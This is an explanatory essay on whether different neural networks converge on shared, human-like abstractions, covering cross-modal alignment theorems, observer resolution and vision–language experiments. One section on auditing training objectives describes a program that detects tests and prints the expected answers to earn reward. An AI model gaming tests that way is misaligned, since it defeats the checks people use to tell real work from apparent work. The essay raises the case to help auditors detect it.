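- Each modality m shows a state as an observation gₘ(z), and no two states look the same in any modality. (Mathematicians call such a function injective.)
- Training pairs the same states with the same frequency in every modality.
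- The best solution to the training problem is unique, except that one can rotate the whole representation.

Write fₘ for the network that has learned modality m perfectly. Then there is a single representation h of the world such that

fₘ(gₘ(z)) = Qₘ h(z),

where Qₘ is a rotation (possibly with a reflection). A network that has seen only pictures and one that has seen only text therefore arrange the world identically.

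The proof is short. No two states look the same, so each picture and caption can be relabelled with the state it shows. The objective depends only on which states are paired in training and how often, so after relabelling, both networks have the same optimization problem and therefore the same solutions. The result depends mostly on the assumptions, particularly the third. Condensation also required two learners to start from the same given variables.

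The third assumption is strong even in a world of four equally common scenes: a dog on a beach, a dog in snow, a bus on a beach and a bus in snow. If a network records one number about each scene, and every positive pair shows the same object in two places chosen at random, the number will separate dogs from buses. It will separate beach from snow if every pair instead shows the same place with objects chosen at random. Even if two such networks have seen the same scenes equally often and learned perfectly, one network's number gives no information about the other's.

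Now suppose a share w of the pairs keep the object and the rest keep the place. The network records the object if w is above 50% and the place if it is below. Moving w from 51% to 49% therefore makes the network switch entirely from recording the object to recording the place. *Abstractions are not Natural* reports a suggestion that small changes in a learner's goals should change its abstractions only slightly. In this example, that is true except when w is close to 50%.

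A network that can record two numbers, by contrast, records both object and place as long as w is neither 0 nor 1, so all such networks agree even when their mixtures differ. Greater capacity can therefore make a difference in objectives harmless, provided that each objective gives some weight to the same distinctions. This fits the defender's condition that the learners be general and capable.

Balestriero and LeCun also limit how far two networks can differ when their pairs differ. Let M(z, z′) be the frequency with which training pairs states z and z′, divided by √(p(z) · p(z′)), where p(z) is the probability of a state. For a standard form of the objective, after the best rotation,

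typical distance between the two representations ≤ (2√2 / δ) · ‖M₁ − M₂‖.

The last factor is the overall difference between the two tables of pairs. The gap δ measures how much more reliably the pairs preserve the weakest distinction the network records than the strongest one it leaves out. In the example with one number, δ is 2w − 1 when w is above one half, so the guarantee disappears as w falls toward one half, where the concept flips. In 300 small random worlds, the bound always held but was loose, since the true distance was never more than 18% of it.

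### The cost of recording the wording

Real observations contain details that the state of the world doesn't determine. The same scene can be captioned in many different ways, and a photograph has a viewpoint that no caption mentions. Balestriero and LeCun call such details nuisance, but only for the purpose of agreement between modalities. A robot that steers by a camera, for example, needs to keep track of its viewpoint.

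Captions of the same scene by different people usually differ in wording, but two fragments of one caption share it, so an objective that pairs fragments rewards the network for recording the wording as well as the scene. In the mathematical model, a network uses some of its k dimensions for nuisance information, such as wording, exactly when the pairs preserve some piece of it more reliably than the k-th clearest distinction between states. If the network uses r dimensions this way, its squared distance from any network in another modality is at least 2r, compared with 2k for completely unrelated representations. No rotation can remove this distance, because the other network has nothing that corresponds to the wording.

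Language models mostly learn by predicting the next word. Balestriero and LeCun point out that this objective has a similar form, because it pairs the beginning of a text with its continuation, and both share the author's style. Their theorem doesn't strictly cover next-word prediction, so they treat language models' poorer agreement with vision models as a prediction to test.

They trained text networks on human captions of 29,000 photographs, with five captions for each. The networks had the same size and differed mainly in their objective. A separate image network learned from crops of the photographs. On 1,000 new photographs and captions, the neighbour scores with the image network were:

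| Objective of the text network | Neighbour score |
|---|---|
| Match different captions of one photograph | 0.062 |
| Match fragments of one caption | 0.047 |
| Predict the next word | 0.042 |
| Predict the next word in two captions of one photograph, placed end to end | 0.043 |
| None (untrained) | 0.010 |

Chance is also 0.010, so an untrained text network and an image network agree no more than chance, unlike two untrained language models. The network in the fourth row also had information about which captions belong together, but this hardly helped until the objective required the network to treat those captions as the same.

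The order of the scores fits the nuisance account. In the 32 leading dimensions, the scene accounted for about 80% of the first network's representation, 66% of the second's and 61% of the third's. But wording can't be the whole explanation. For the first network, the theorem sets a minimum squared distance of 12.6 from DINOv2, a widely used vision network, and the actual value was 33.5 out of a possible 64. Some of the remaining distance may come from DINOv2, because it trained on crops, which share a viewpoint.

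Video can improve the pairs for both images and text, since a clip shows one scene in many frames. With about 7,000 clips and 20 captions for each, the neighbour score was 0.067 when the image network matched different frames and the text network matched different captions. It was 0.059 with better pairs only for text, 0.043 with better pairs only for images, and 0.039 with neither. DINOv2 agreed more closely with the image network trained on crops (0.144) than with the one trained on different frames (0.132). The network trained on crops had an objective more like DINOv2's own, although according to the theory the one trained on different frames should be closer to the scene itself.

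### Did the text network learn from pictures?

A text network with 109 million parameters, trained on the texts that accompany 940 million web images, scored 0.184 with DINOv2 on the captioned Wikipedia pictures that Huh and colleagues had used. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.154. A network the same size as the first, trained to predict the next word in the same texts, scored 0.111. In this comparison, the objective mattered more than a 660-fold difference in size, but the language models date from 2024 or earlier, so the strongest current models might score differently.

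The score is an average over three training runs. An earlier run, with a different setting for how strongly the objective spreads out the representations, scored only 0.121. Balestriero and LeCun chose the setting for the later runs after seeing this result, so they partly tuned the setting to the test. The average over all four runs is 0.168, still higher than the score of every language model they tried.

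A more serious concern is that a vision system helped produce two thirds of the text network's texts, although the network itself received no images. Each image came with three texts. One was its alt-text, the short description that a website attaches to an image. The other two came from an image captioner, a program that processed the picture with the vision half of CLIP.

Balestriero and LeCun checked how much this matters, using smaller networks and the texts of 50 million images:

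| Texts for each image | Pairs match different texts | Pairs match altered copies of one text |
|---|---|---|
| Alt-text and two machine captions | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Two machine captions | 0.096 | 0.092 |
| Alt-text only | – | 0.056 |

Machine captions raise the score from 0.056 to 0.092 even with the poorer pairs, perhaps partly because they describe what is visible, which alt-texts often don't. The choice of pairs makes almost no difference to this score when the machine captions are the only texts, but it makes a large difference when a pair can join an alt-text to a machine caption. Such pairs may teach the network which parts of ordinary web text correspond to something visible, which is information from pictures.

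Another test removed the captioner and had a language model paraphrase each alt-text without seeing the image. The network learned to match each paraphrase to its alt-text. On the texts of about 2 million images it scored 0.060, compared with 0.107 for a network that also had the machine captions and 0.055 for one that matched altered copies of the alt-text. Better pairs therefore did help on the Wikipedia pictures, but only slightly. They helped more clearly on a different test, which used a fitted rotation to find the right caption for a photograph. The network trained with paraphrases succeeded for 23% of photographs, and the one trained on altered copies for 18%.

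So visual information did enter the text side, and the advantage over much larger language models depends on it. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge this. The comparisons between objectives on identical texts are more reliable, but even there someone had to specify which texts describe the same scene. In the first experiment, people who had looked at the photographs did this. The theorem assumes that the learners share a criterion for sameness, and in practice people or their software supplied it.

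### Different eyes, one prediction task

A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained world models with the same objective but different vision networks. They used five simulated tasks, including finding a way through a maze and manipulating a rope. The vision networks had already been trained and stayed fixed while the world models learned. Three were transformers. DINOv2 had learned from crops of photographs, SigLIP from captioned pictures, and MAE by filling in missing parts of pictures. The fourth, ResNet, has an older convolutional design, which builds up an image from small neighbouring patches.

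The researchers compared each predictor with a reference predictor that used DINOv2. Over ten rounds of training, the neighbour scores of the SigLIP and MAE predictors rose on most tasks, while the ResNet predictor stayed far from the reference. The vision networks alone don't explain the agreement. It usually fell when the networks' output was passed through a barely trained predictor, then often recovered as the predictor learned. The predictors did not generally become more like their own vision networks as they trained.

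To test whether the predictors could use each other's representations, the researchers joined the first three layers of one to the last three of another and trained only a small adapter between them. In the maze, the combined systems reached the goal in 72% to 90% of trials. In a harder task with a wall, the combinations of DINOv2 and SigLIP succeeded in 62% and 64% of trials, but those that began with MAE layers almost always failed.

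A shared objective can therefore make different learners more alike, within limits. Longer training did not steadily increase agreement any further. The researchers attribute ResNet's difference from the other models to its architecture, but the ResNet predictor also performed worst on four of the five tasks. It may have differed because it never learned the tasks well, which would fit the earlier finding that weak models differ from one another. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

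### What to ask about an AI system's objectives

Most large AI systems go through several kinds of training, so an auditor should ask what each stage rewarded. A language model first learns to predict very varied text, which is like having many tasks at once. Developers may then train it on a much narrower set of problems, such as programming exercises with automatic tests, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. None of these experiments measured how this narrower training affects the abstractions of a leading language model. The CLIP and Atlantis results are reasons to compare the model's agreement with people before and after the narrow stage instead of relying on a score from the first stage.

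The auditor should also check which outcomes the objective rewards equally. A program that solves an exercise and one that only detects the tests and prints the expected answers earn the same reward, because both pass. A human reviewer would see whether the program solves the exercise as the most important difference between the two. The model may well have learned to tell them apart in earlier training, but the reward does not train it to act on that difference.

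The network that predicts how long patients stay in hospital may treat pneumonia and a broken hip as nearly the same if both usually mean a week in bed. A doctor has to distinguish them because they need different treatment. If the network is also trained to predict which drugs will work and what the next scan will show, it is much more likely to learn the doctor's distinction. Adding a hundred more predictions about the length of stay would help much less, so the variety of the tasks is more informative than their number.

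Park's experiment also suggests a test for concepts that a system acquires late. Suppose a hospital updates its network with scans of a new disease, training it only to answer questions about how long patients stay. The auditor can then ask the network about something not covered in the update, such as which known illness the new one most resembles or which part of the lung it affects. If the network answers well about familiar diseases but fails on the new one, it has learned to predict the length of stay without connecting the disease to the concepts it shares with doctors.

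## Checking whether the learners work at the same resolution

Two learners can watch the same thing for the same purpose and still differ in how finely they measure it. This matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis because its standard example, the gas in a sealed box, assumes instruments too coarse to track individual molecules.

### Does pressure depend on who is measuring?

In 2024 Wentworth discussed this with Martín Soto, another AI safety researcher. Soto suggested that pressure is a useful abstraction only for those who care about large-scale patterns, as people do. Someone who cared about the exact position of one molecule would have no use for it.

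Wentworth replied that pressure would still be natural for that person. Suppose they measure the gas now and want to know where the molecule will be some time later. Pressure, volume and temperature carry nearly all the information that passes from the earlier state of the gas to the later one, and the molecule's position is part of the later state. If they want only a fine detail, such as the tenth binary digit of the position, no measurement will let them do better than guessing, so they need no abstraction.

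Soto objected that this doesn't make pressure useful to the learners. You can sort the possible states of the gas by pressure or by where the molecule is, and knowing the pressure doesn't help you work out where the molecule is. Wentworth answered that learners can't freely choose what to track. Their instruments, which are never infinitely precise, determine which states they can tell apart. Collisions amplify whatever the instruments miss, so pressure, volume and temperature are the only useful summaries left. A learner's goals can only lead it to discard more information.

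Soto concluded that observers with different senses can distinguish different sets of states, and so may end up with different summaries. Wentworth agreed, but he still expects general learners to understand each other, because a learner that may discover its immediate goals late has reason to track many abstractions and to pick up new ones as needed, building instruments if necessary. If an AI system developed a goal about tiny molecular patterns, he thinks people could understand those patterns once they paid attention to them. Soto found this reasonable but wanted a more quantitative argument.

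For the gas, at least, calculation supports Wentworth. A molecule in ordinary air travels nearly 200 times its own width between collisions, so each collision multiplies an error in its path roughly a hundredfold. Ten more decimal digits of precision would let an observer follow the molecules through about five more collisions, which take less than a billionth of a second. Two observers whose instruments differ in precision by a factor of ten billion would therefore need the same summaries for any longer prediction. According to *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*, even a superintelligence would make the same predictions about such a gas as a human scientist.

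The same post attributes this to sensitivity to tiny details, not to size, since even large-scale facts about the gas become unpredictable unless the collisions conserve them. Tiny details can also have lasting effects. For example, a single changed letter in a person's DNA can persist for life and cause a disease. A learner whose resolution is too coarse to read DNA will therefore lack an abstraction that matters at the scale of whole people.

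### Two sensors and a faint signal

Suppose that two sensors measure the same signal, each with its own random error. The signal follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the errors follow one with standard deviation σ. The information that the two readings share is

I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), where ρ = s² / (s² + σ²).

Here are the results for a strong signal and a faint one, each measured on its own:

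| Sensor noise σ | Strong signal (s = 1) | Faint signal (s = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8 bits | 0.00007 bits |
| 0.01 | 6.1 bits | 0.21 bits |
| 0.001 | 9.5 bits | 2.8 bits |

A learner with the noisiest sensors could ignore the faint signal and lose only one bit of predictive accuracy in about 14,000 pairs of readings, so it has almost no reason to posit a latent variable. A learner with the best sensors would lose nearly three bits on every pair. The second learner would therefore form this abstraction and the first would not, even though they observe the same world and both will find the strong signal.

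The faint signal meets the mediation condition of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem for both learners, because the errors are independent once you know the signal. The redundancy condition fails for the learner with poor sensors, because one reading from a poor sensor carries only 0.007 bits about the signal, compared with 3.3 bits from a good one.

The learner with poor sensors can't sharpen a single reading, but the learner with good sensors can blur its readings until they look like the other's. The two can therefore still share observables at the coarser resolution, and the theorem can apply to concepts that show up there.

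The learner can, however, take more readings. Averaging 10,000 reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.001, provided the errors are independent and the signal stays constant. At one reading per second, this takes nearly three hours. If the signal changes every minute, the learner gets only 60 readings of each value, and two such averages share about 0.11 bits of information. A learner's resolution therefore depends partly on how long the signal stays constant.

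### Why some scales have good summaries

Physicists often treat many detailed states of a system as one, which they call coarse-graining. It works best when some features of the system settle much faster than others, a condition called separation of timescales. In a closed room, collisions scramble the molecules' velocities within about a billionth of a second. Differences in pressure even out in about a hundredth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the room, but differences in temperature can last for many minutes.

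Someone who takes a reading every second can use one pressure for the whole room, but may need several temperatures for different parts of it. The same would be true with a reading every five seconds. But someone who takes 10,000 readings per second will detect sound waves, so one pressure will no longer be enough. Summaries stay the same while the time between readings falls in a gap between the system's timescales, and change when it crosses one of those timescales.

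Some systems have no such gap between scales. Turbulent water contains eddies of many sizes, from metres down to millimetres, and the large ones pass energy to the smaller ones. So even a modest change in resolution changes which eddies a learner has to describe.

Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, explain how much of this depends on the observer. A macrostate is a group of detailed states that an observer treats as one. They point out that macrostates can't be purely subjective, because then an ice cube would melt when someone became sufficiently ignorant of it. Macrostates can't be purely objective either, because then everyone would have to use the same level of description, and physicists successfully describe the same fluid by its overall averages, by its density at each place or by the number of molecules in each small range of positions and velocities.

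On their account, the observer contributes the observables and the system's dynamics determine the rest. The observer should treat two histories of readings as the same state exactly when

P(future readings | history 1) = P(future readings | history 2).

Shalizi and Moore group together histories of observations that lead to the same predictions about the future. They show that, for given observables, this is the coarsest grouping that predicts as well as the full history does. If the current readings alone predict less well than the history, the observer has to add variables. For a gas near equilibrium, pressure, volume and temperature are enough.

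Two people who photograph the same swinging pendulum at different rates can need different summaries of its motion. Someone who takes many photographs per swing needs the pendulum's velocity as well as its position, because one photograph doesn't show which way it is moving. Someone who takes exactly one photograph per full swing always finds it in the same place and needs neither. Each has the best summary for what they observe, and that summary is determined by the pendulum and the timing of the photographs rather than invented by the observer.

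### A classifier that sees four sizes at once

Kulveit proposes a remedy for the classifier that labels an apple as a toaster, which is to force the network to be consistent across scales. He argues that networks trained on internet pictures do converge on human-like visual concepts, but only under that constraint.

His evidence is a classifier from *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), built for photographs only 32 pixels wide. It makes copies of each photograph at 16, 8 and 4 pixels, enlarges them back to full size and stacks them on the original. It also adds noise and small shifts to every copy, to imitate the small movements of the human eye and the way vision blurs away from its centre. The network classifies the whole stack at once, and its intermediate layers also contribute to the final answer.

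Fort and Lakshminarayanan then searched for changes to a photograph that would make the classifier give a particular wrong answer. Such changes look like noise to people when made for an ordinary classifier, but with this one, an extra edge divided a pear into two apples, a dark outline turned a white cloud into the snow on a mountain, and an elephant became a dinosaur by turning green and spiky. These demonstrations allowed changes of up to half the brightness range, sixteen times the limit in the standard test of robustness. Within the standard limit, the best versions still classified about 78% of photographs correctly on a test with 10 categories and 51% on one with 100, or about 72% and 48% without extra training on altered photographs.

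Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested the publicly released version of the classifier more rigorously and reduced its accuracy from 62% to 11% on the first test and from 48% to 14% on the second. People could understand only some of the changes that fooled it. So the classifier still made many errors that no person would make, and changes that people could understand were poor evidence of robustness.

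Later work also weakens Kulveit's inference from another direction. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, used ordinary CLIP models, which had no constraint across scales, and searched for pictures that the models would match to a given description. Adjusting the pixels directly produced noise. They then built each picture as a sum of layers, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, and adjusted all the layers together while adding noise and small shifts. This produced recognisable volcanic eruptions and views of Cambridge at night. (*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the same technique to study a model that handles both text and pictures.)

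CLIP's concept of a volcano therefore already included both pictures that people recognise and patterns that look like noise, and the search method determined which kind turned up. The search method may also explain the pears and elephants, even if the concepts of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifier are no more human than CLIP's. That classifier processes every photograph at four sizes, so any search for changes that fool it works on all four at once.

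The evidence supports a weaker claim than Kulveit's. Looking at several scales favours the part of a network's concept that people share, but ordinary networks have that part too, and training on four sizes did not remove the rest. A fairer test would be to train two networks that differ only in the constraint across scales, then apply the same searches and the strongest known attacks to both.

### Convergence on the human-scale world

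In 2026 a researcher with a background in theoretical physics and philosophy argued that current AI systems converge on the human-scale world. Cameras and microphones record roughly what people can see and hear. Networks learn about dogs and chairs because their data are full of things of that size. Adding satellite images and medical scans would widen the range, but people also designed the instruments that produce them. A system trained only on quantum simulations, or only on the distribution of galaxies, might form concepts with no counterpart in ours.

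She doubts that a system trained on all of these would arrive at one unified picture, though a defender of universality could argue that it would. Her reason is that physical theories for different scales don't always merge smoothly. For example, physicists can treat light as rays when its wavelength is very small compared with everything around it. Where many rays bunch together, as in the bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool, ray optics predicts infinite brightness. The actual pattern has fine fringes, which physicists explain with mathematics that combines the ray and wave descriptions. A learner that moved from one scale to another might similarly need new concepts in between, not just sharper versions of its old ones.

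She also argues that even the summaries of a gas depend on a human choice, since physicists must divide the gas's possible states into cells of some size before they can count them. This argument is less convincing, because changing the cell size for an ordinary gas adds a constant to the entropy but doesn't affect which measurements predict what the gas will do. And by Shalizi and Moore's result, most ways of grouping the states would give poor predictions.

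One commenter, who had trained networks on which things occur close together in time, thought both sides were partly wrong. Shuffling the order of events removed 95% of the signal, and the same method worked on both text and gene activity, which suggests that the structure of the world matters as well as the source of the data. But convergence was not automatic either. A network that had memorised its texts transferred nothing to new ones, while the same design learned transferable concepts from a collection too large to memorise.

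A critic of Soto argued that the world limits which concepts are any good, even though concepts may also depend on the observer's senses. In the critic's example, almost any mind that models the world would arrive at the concept of pressure, but hardly any would care about the point in America with half the population on each side. Soto replied that nobody denies this influence, but that a world could favour two very different sets of concepts, so convergence needs a separate argument. Gyges, in *On The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, takes the simpler view that networks agree because they represent reality as it is.

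We can't decide between these views from existing evidence. The 59 models of matter deal with atoms and molecules, and the good ones still agree on familiar materials, so convergence is not limited to things the size of dogs and chairs. But we would also expect this agreement if each scale had its own endpoint. It would be more informative to train one system at several scales and check whether the system keeps its concepts at one scale after learning about the others. Even the physicist expects systems trained on human data to keep concepts that people can understand, but she warns that this depends on how developers train them, which could change.

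### Broad and fine categories

Even at the human scale, agreement between people and networks depends on how broad the categories are. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, showed people three pictures at a time and asked which was the odd one out. They put the same questions to vision models, which would match people's majority choice a third of the time by guessing:

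| The three pictures show | Models before extra training | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things from broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two things from one category and one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The models did best at the boundaries between categories and often worst on broad comparisons. One model, for example, placed lizards near plants with similar colours and textures. For the extra training, a teacher network adjusted to imitate human choices supplied many more judgements for the other models to learn from. This training helped most with the broad comparisons, where the models agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other, because the models predicted the majority's answer and individuals often depart from it.

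Language models show a similar weakness within categories. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 of them on 1,049 items from classic psychology experiments. The models' groupings matched the human categories fairly well, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. But people also judge some members of a category to be more typical than others. They consider an orange a more typical fruit than a squash, for example. For most models, the correlation with those judgements was below 0.2. The study excluded closed systems because it required access to the models' representations.

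In both studies, agreement was best at the boundaries between categories that people have names for. This fits the idea that training labels and words mainly teach a network where those boundaries are. If so, a learner's effective resolution depends on both its sensors and what its training rewards it for telling apart.

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, tested this by changing only the labels. They split about a million photographs in half along each of the three main directions in which CLIP's representations of them vary, which gave 2³ = 8 broad classes. They then trained new networks to sort the photographs into these classes. These networks matched human judgements of similarity better than otherwise identical networks trained on the usual 1,000 categories, and better than any of the large existing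 models in the comparison. Even when trained on only 10,000 photographs, a network with the broad labels matched human judgements better than the 1,000-category network trained on the full collection.

The choice of broad classes matters. When Mehta and Bonner split the photographs by raw pixel values instead, the networks resembled brain activity less than untrained networks did. Eight classes defined by hand, based on whether things are natural, large and found indoors, worked nearly as well as the classes from CLIP. Both sets of classes contain human knowledge, since CLIP learned from human captions. But classes taken from a network that had learned without labels or captions gave similar results.

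This doesn't show that a network with eight classes has human concepts at every level. The score is based on all pairs among 1,484 kinds of object, and most pairs come from different broad categories, as about nine in ten would if there were ten categories of equal size. A network could score well while confusing robins with sparrows. Mehta and Bonner also report an advantage in every broad category, but they compare each object with all the others, so this doesn't isolate fine distinctions either. They accept that recognising particular kinds of object requires further learning.

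### Blurring the scan

Either a doctor or a network that reads X-rays may have the finer resolution. Many vision networks shrink every picture to 224 pixels across, while a chest X-ray may be 2,000 pixels wide, so each pixel the network receives averages about 80 of the originals. This can erase a crack a few pixels wide. A network that reads the full image, however, may rely on a faint texture that no doctor notices.

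An auditor can test whether a doctor and a neural network rely on the same level of detail by blurring scans in small steps and recording when each changes their diagnosis. If the network changes its answer between two versions that the doctor can't tell apart, it depends on detail too fine for the doctor to see. Blurring can also confuse a network because it has never seen blurred scans, so the auditor should repeat the test after training a copy on them. If the copy diagnoses the blurred scans as accurately as the original network diagnosed the sharp ones, the illness is visible at the doctor's resolution and the original network used the fine detail only as a shortcut.

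The auditor should then compare the learners' judgements at several levels, such as lung disease against heart disease, pneumonia against other lung diseases, and mild against severe pneumonia. A network that only sorts patients into wards may need just the first distinction, but one that recommends treatment also needs the last. Good agreement about the broader categories is little evidence that it can tell mild from severe pneumonia.

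## Checking whether the learners have the same senses

A doctor can listen to a patient's chest and ask where it hurts, while a network that reads X-rays has only the image. A learner with a coarse instrument can sometimes compensate by taking more readings, but taking more X-rays will not record sound. If an abstraction depends on a sense that a learner lacks, the learner can form it only by getting the information some other way.

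### Why the choice of sense might not matter

Huh and colleagues argue that different modalities lead to one representation. Their argument starts with an idealised world made up of a sequence of separate events. A camera turns each event into a picture, and a writer turns it into a sentence. Both conversions must be one-to-one, meaning that a given event always gives the same picture and the same sentence, and different events never share a picture or a sentence.

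1. A network receives pairs of observations. Some pairs come from events close together in time, and the rest are random. The network has to tell the two kinds of pair apart, which makes it a contrastive learner.
2. The best guess depends on the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often than chance the two observations occur together.
3. The network makes its guess by multiplying the two representations together, as in a kernel. Training therefore pushes each product towards the PMI of the pair, plus a constant.
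4. Because the conversions are one-to-one, two pictures occur together exactly as often as the events they show, and so do the two matching sentences. The PMI is the same for all three.

With x for pictures, y for sentences and z for events, a vision network f and a language network g then satisfy

⟨f(x₁), f(x₂)⟩ − c = PMI(z₁, z₂) = ⟨g(y₁), g(y₂)⟩ − c′,

where c and c′ are constants. The two networks have the same table of similarities, provided that the world is smooth enough for some representation to reproduce that table exactly.

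Colour is a good test because nobody can see a colour by reading about it. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in small photographs, and compared the result with the arrangements inside language models. Both arrangements roughly matched how similar the colours look to people.

### When a sense loses information

Suppose that a machine hands out red and blue balls and red and blue cubes, one at a time. Each object has the same colour as the one before it 90% of the time and, independently, the same shape 80% of the time. One learner sees the objects and another only feels them. For two objects in a row, the PMI in bits is:

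| The two objects have | Sight | Touch |
|---|---|---|
| Same colour, same shape | 1.53 | 0.68 |
| Same colour, different shape | −0.47 | −1.32 |
| Different colour, same shape | −1.64 | 0.68 |
| Different colour, different shape | −3.64 | −1.32 |

For the learner that sees, the red ball is closer to the red cube (−0.47) than to the blue ball (−1.64). The red ball is closest to the blue ball for the learner that feels, because the two balls are indistinguishable by touch. A neighbour score with one neighbour per object would be zero, even though both learners have learned perfectly.

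The representation by sight still contains the whole representation by touch, because each number for sight is the number for touch plus a term for colour. That term is 0.85 when the colours match and −2.32 when they don't. In the terms of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, shape is redundant between the two senses because either one reveals it, but colour is not.

Huh and colleagues propose that the information the two inputs share sets a ceiling on agreement in such cases. Here the ceiling is one bit, because sight conveys two bits about each object and touch conveys one. The researchers give no formula for turning shared bits into an agreement score, and the example shows why that is hard, since learners can share half the information and still have a neighbour score of zero. They also leave open whether the ceiling matters in practice. CLIP is rewarded in training only for capturing what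 pictures and captions share, yet it does well on many purely visual tasks.

A preliminary test used photographs with long, detailed captions, which a language model summarised at several shorter lengths. The more detail the captions kept, the more closely the language models' representations matched the vision models'. The brief Wikipedia captions may therefore explain part of the gap between the paper's top score of 0.16 and the maximum of 1.

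### A different form or different information

Two modalities can carry the same information in different forms, or each can carry information that the other lacks. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, separated these cases with artificial data. Each example had two inputs that shared some features, while other features appeared in only one input. The second input passed through a scrambling network, which changed its form but was meant to keep all its information. The researchers trained a separate network on each input to predict the same label, and varied how many of the features that determined the label were unique to one input.

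The highest agreement reached at any network depth almost always fell as the number of unique features rose, with a rank correlation between −0.83 and −1.00 at five levels of scrambling. When the inputs shared every relevant feature, deeper networks could undo the scrambling, and agreement rose. Extra depth helped much less when each input had a lot of unique information. A more capable learner can therefore overcome differences in how inputs present the same information, but it can't recover information missing from its own input.

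The same happened with real models. GPT-4 wrote ten versions of the captions of Wikipedia pictures, with 10% to 100% of the content absent from the picture. As that share grew, the highest agreement between language models and DINOv2 fell (rank correlation −0.95).

Agreement between modalities also doesn't always go with better performance. Huh and colleagues found that language models closer to DINOv2 did better at common-sense reasoning and mathematics. An earlier version of *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment* reports mixed correlations between agreement and performance on several collections of real recordings. They were 0.94 and 0.97 for recognising digits from pictures and from speech, which contain the same information, but ranged from −0.38 to 0.53 for judging emotion, sentiment, humour or sarcasm from videos. This makes sense for sarcasm, where the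 tone of voice often contradicts the words, because a voice network and a text network that agreed perfectly would have lost the contradiction.

These results are only correlations. *To Align or Not to Align* (2025) points out that Tjandrasuwita and colleagues never changed the strength of agreement itself, and proposes a training method that does.

### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

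Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, examined the evidence for a shared representation of pictures and text in the most detail. One of them is Efros, the adviser who thinks that Huh and colleagues are wrong. They looked up the neighbours of the same 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures, but let the networks choose those neighbours from ever larger collections. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, a language model with 3 billion parameters, the scores were:

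| Items to choose from | Ten neighbours | One neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The lower scores are still far above chance, but two identical representations would score 1 on any collection. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement stayed about the same at every collection size.

The caption "Lighthouse on Schiermonnikoog", which names a Dutch island, shows how sample size changes the comparison. Among 1,024 captions, the ten that the language model places nearest to it include ones about a Swiss mountain, a street in Vienna and a brewpub. Among a million, they include ones about a beach on the same island, a map of its national park and several other lighthouses. Two networks can match on the small sample just because it has nothing closer, but to match on the large one they have to both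 rank the island above the type of building, or both do the reverse.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the original score measured agreement about broad categories. They say the same about the neighbour agreement that remained after Gröger and colleagues' calibration, because the ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items are roughly the nearest 1%. Similarly, in a collection of a million items, the link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models disappeared when the comparison used ten neighbours and returned when it used the nearest 1%.

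The drop would mean little if any two networks disagreed when they had enough items to choose from. Koepke and colleagues therefore compared networks of the same modality, using one nearest neighbour per item. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62 when compared with each other in collections of up to a million items, and two sizes of DINOv2 scored between 0.35 and 0.45. Networks from one family ought to agree, so this is an easy test, but DINOv2 and the vision half of CLIP, which were trained quite differently, also kept strong agreement. However, both networks in a same-modality pair receive identical files, whereas a picture and its caption are different inputs. A fairer comparison would give two language models captions of each picture written by different people.

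Poor captions don't explain the drop either. When Google's Gemini wrote new descriptions of about 500 words for the million pictures, scores were higher overall but still fell as the collection grew. The researchers found the same pattern with larger networks, with other families of models, and between text and video or sound in collections of up to 100,000 items.

### The same category, but different neighbours

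Two networks' nearest neighbours might differ because both are poor matches, or because they are different good ones. Koepke and colleagues checked this with photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, 49 of each kind. The nearest neighbour was of the right kind 46% of the time for DINOv2 and 58% for OpenLLaMA, but the two models had the same nearest neighbour only about 11% of the time.

Koepke and colleagues treat 11% as low, but it also shows some agreement on details. Even if both learners always found the right kind and then picked at random among its 49 items, they would choose the same item only about 2% of the time. With only one photograph of each kind, they made the same choice 23% of the time, and often made the same mistake, such as matching a bookshop with a library.

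A later version of the paper compares vision–language agreement with the agreement between two vision networks. Besides CKA, it uses a score that ranks all pairs of pictures by distance in each network and correlates the two rankings:

| What the score compares | Vision–language agreement, as a share of vision–vision agreement |
|---|---|
| The main directions in which pictures vary (CKA) | 83–92% |
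| The ranking of distances among all pictures | 51–58% |
| The ranking of distances within one kind of object | 77–85% |

The first two rows differ because CKA gives most weight to a few broad distinctions. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest directions in each network, the rankings from vision and language networks correlated at 0.75. When they included every direction, the correlation fell to 0.55, while for two networks of the same modality it hardly changed. The weaker directions are therefore not noise, since they are similar among vision networks and among language models, though not between the two groups.

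Koepke and colleagues conclude that the modalities share broad categories but organise the details differently. The third row of the table doesn't fit this well, because agreement is closer to the same-modality level when only pictures of one kind of object are compared than when all pictures are. Much of the disagreement seems to be about comparisons between kinds, such as whether a dog on a sofa is more like a wolf or another sofa.

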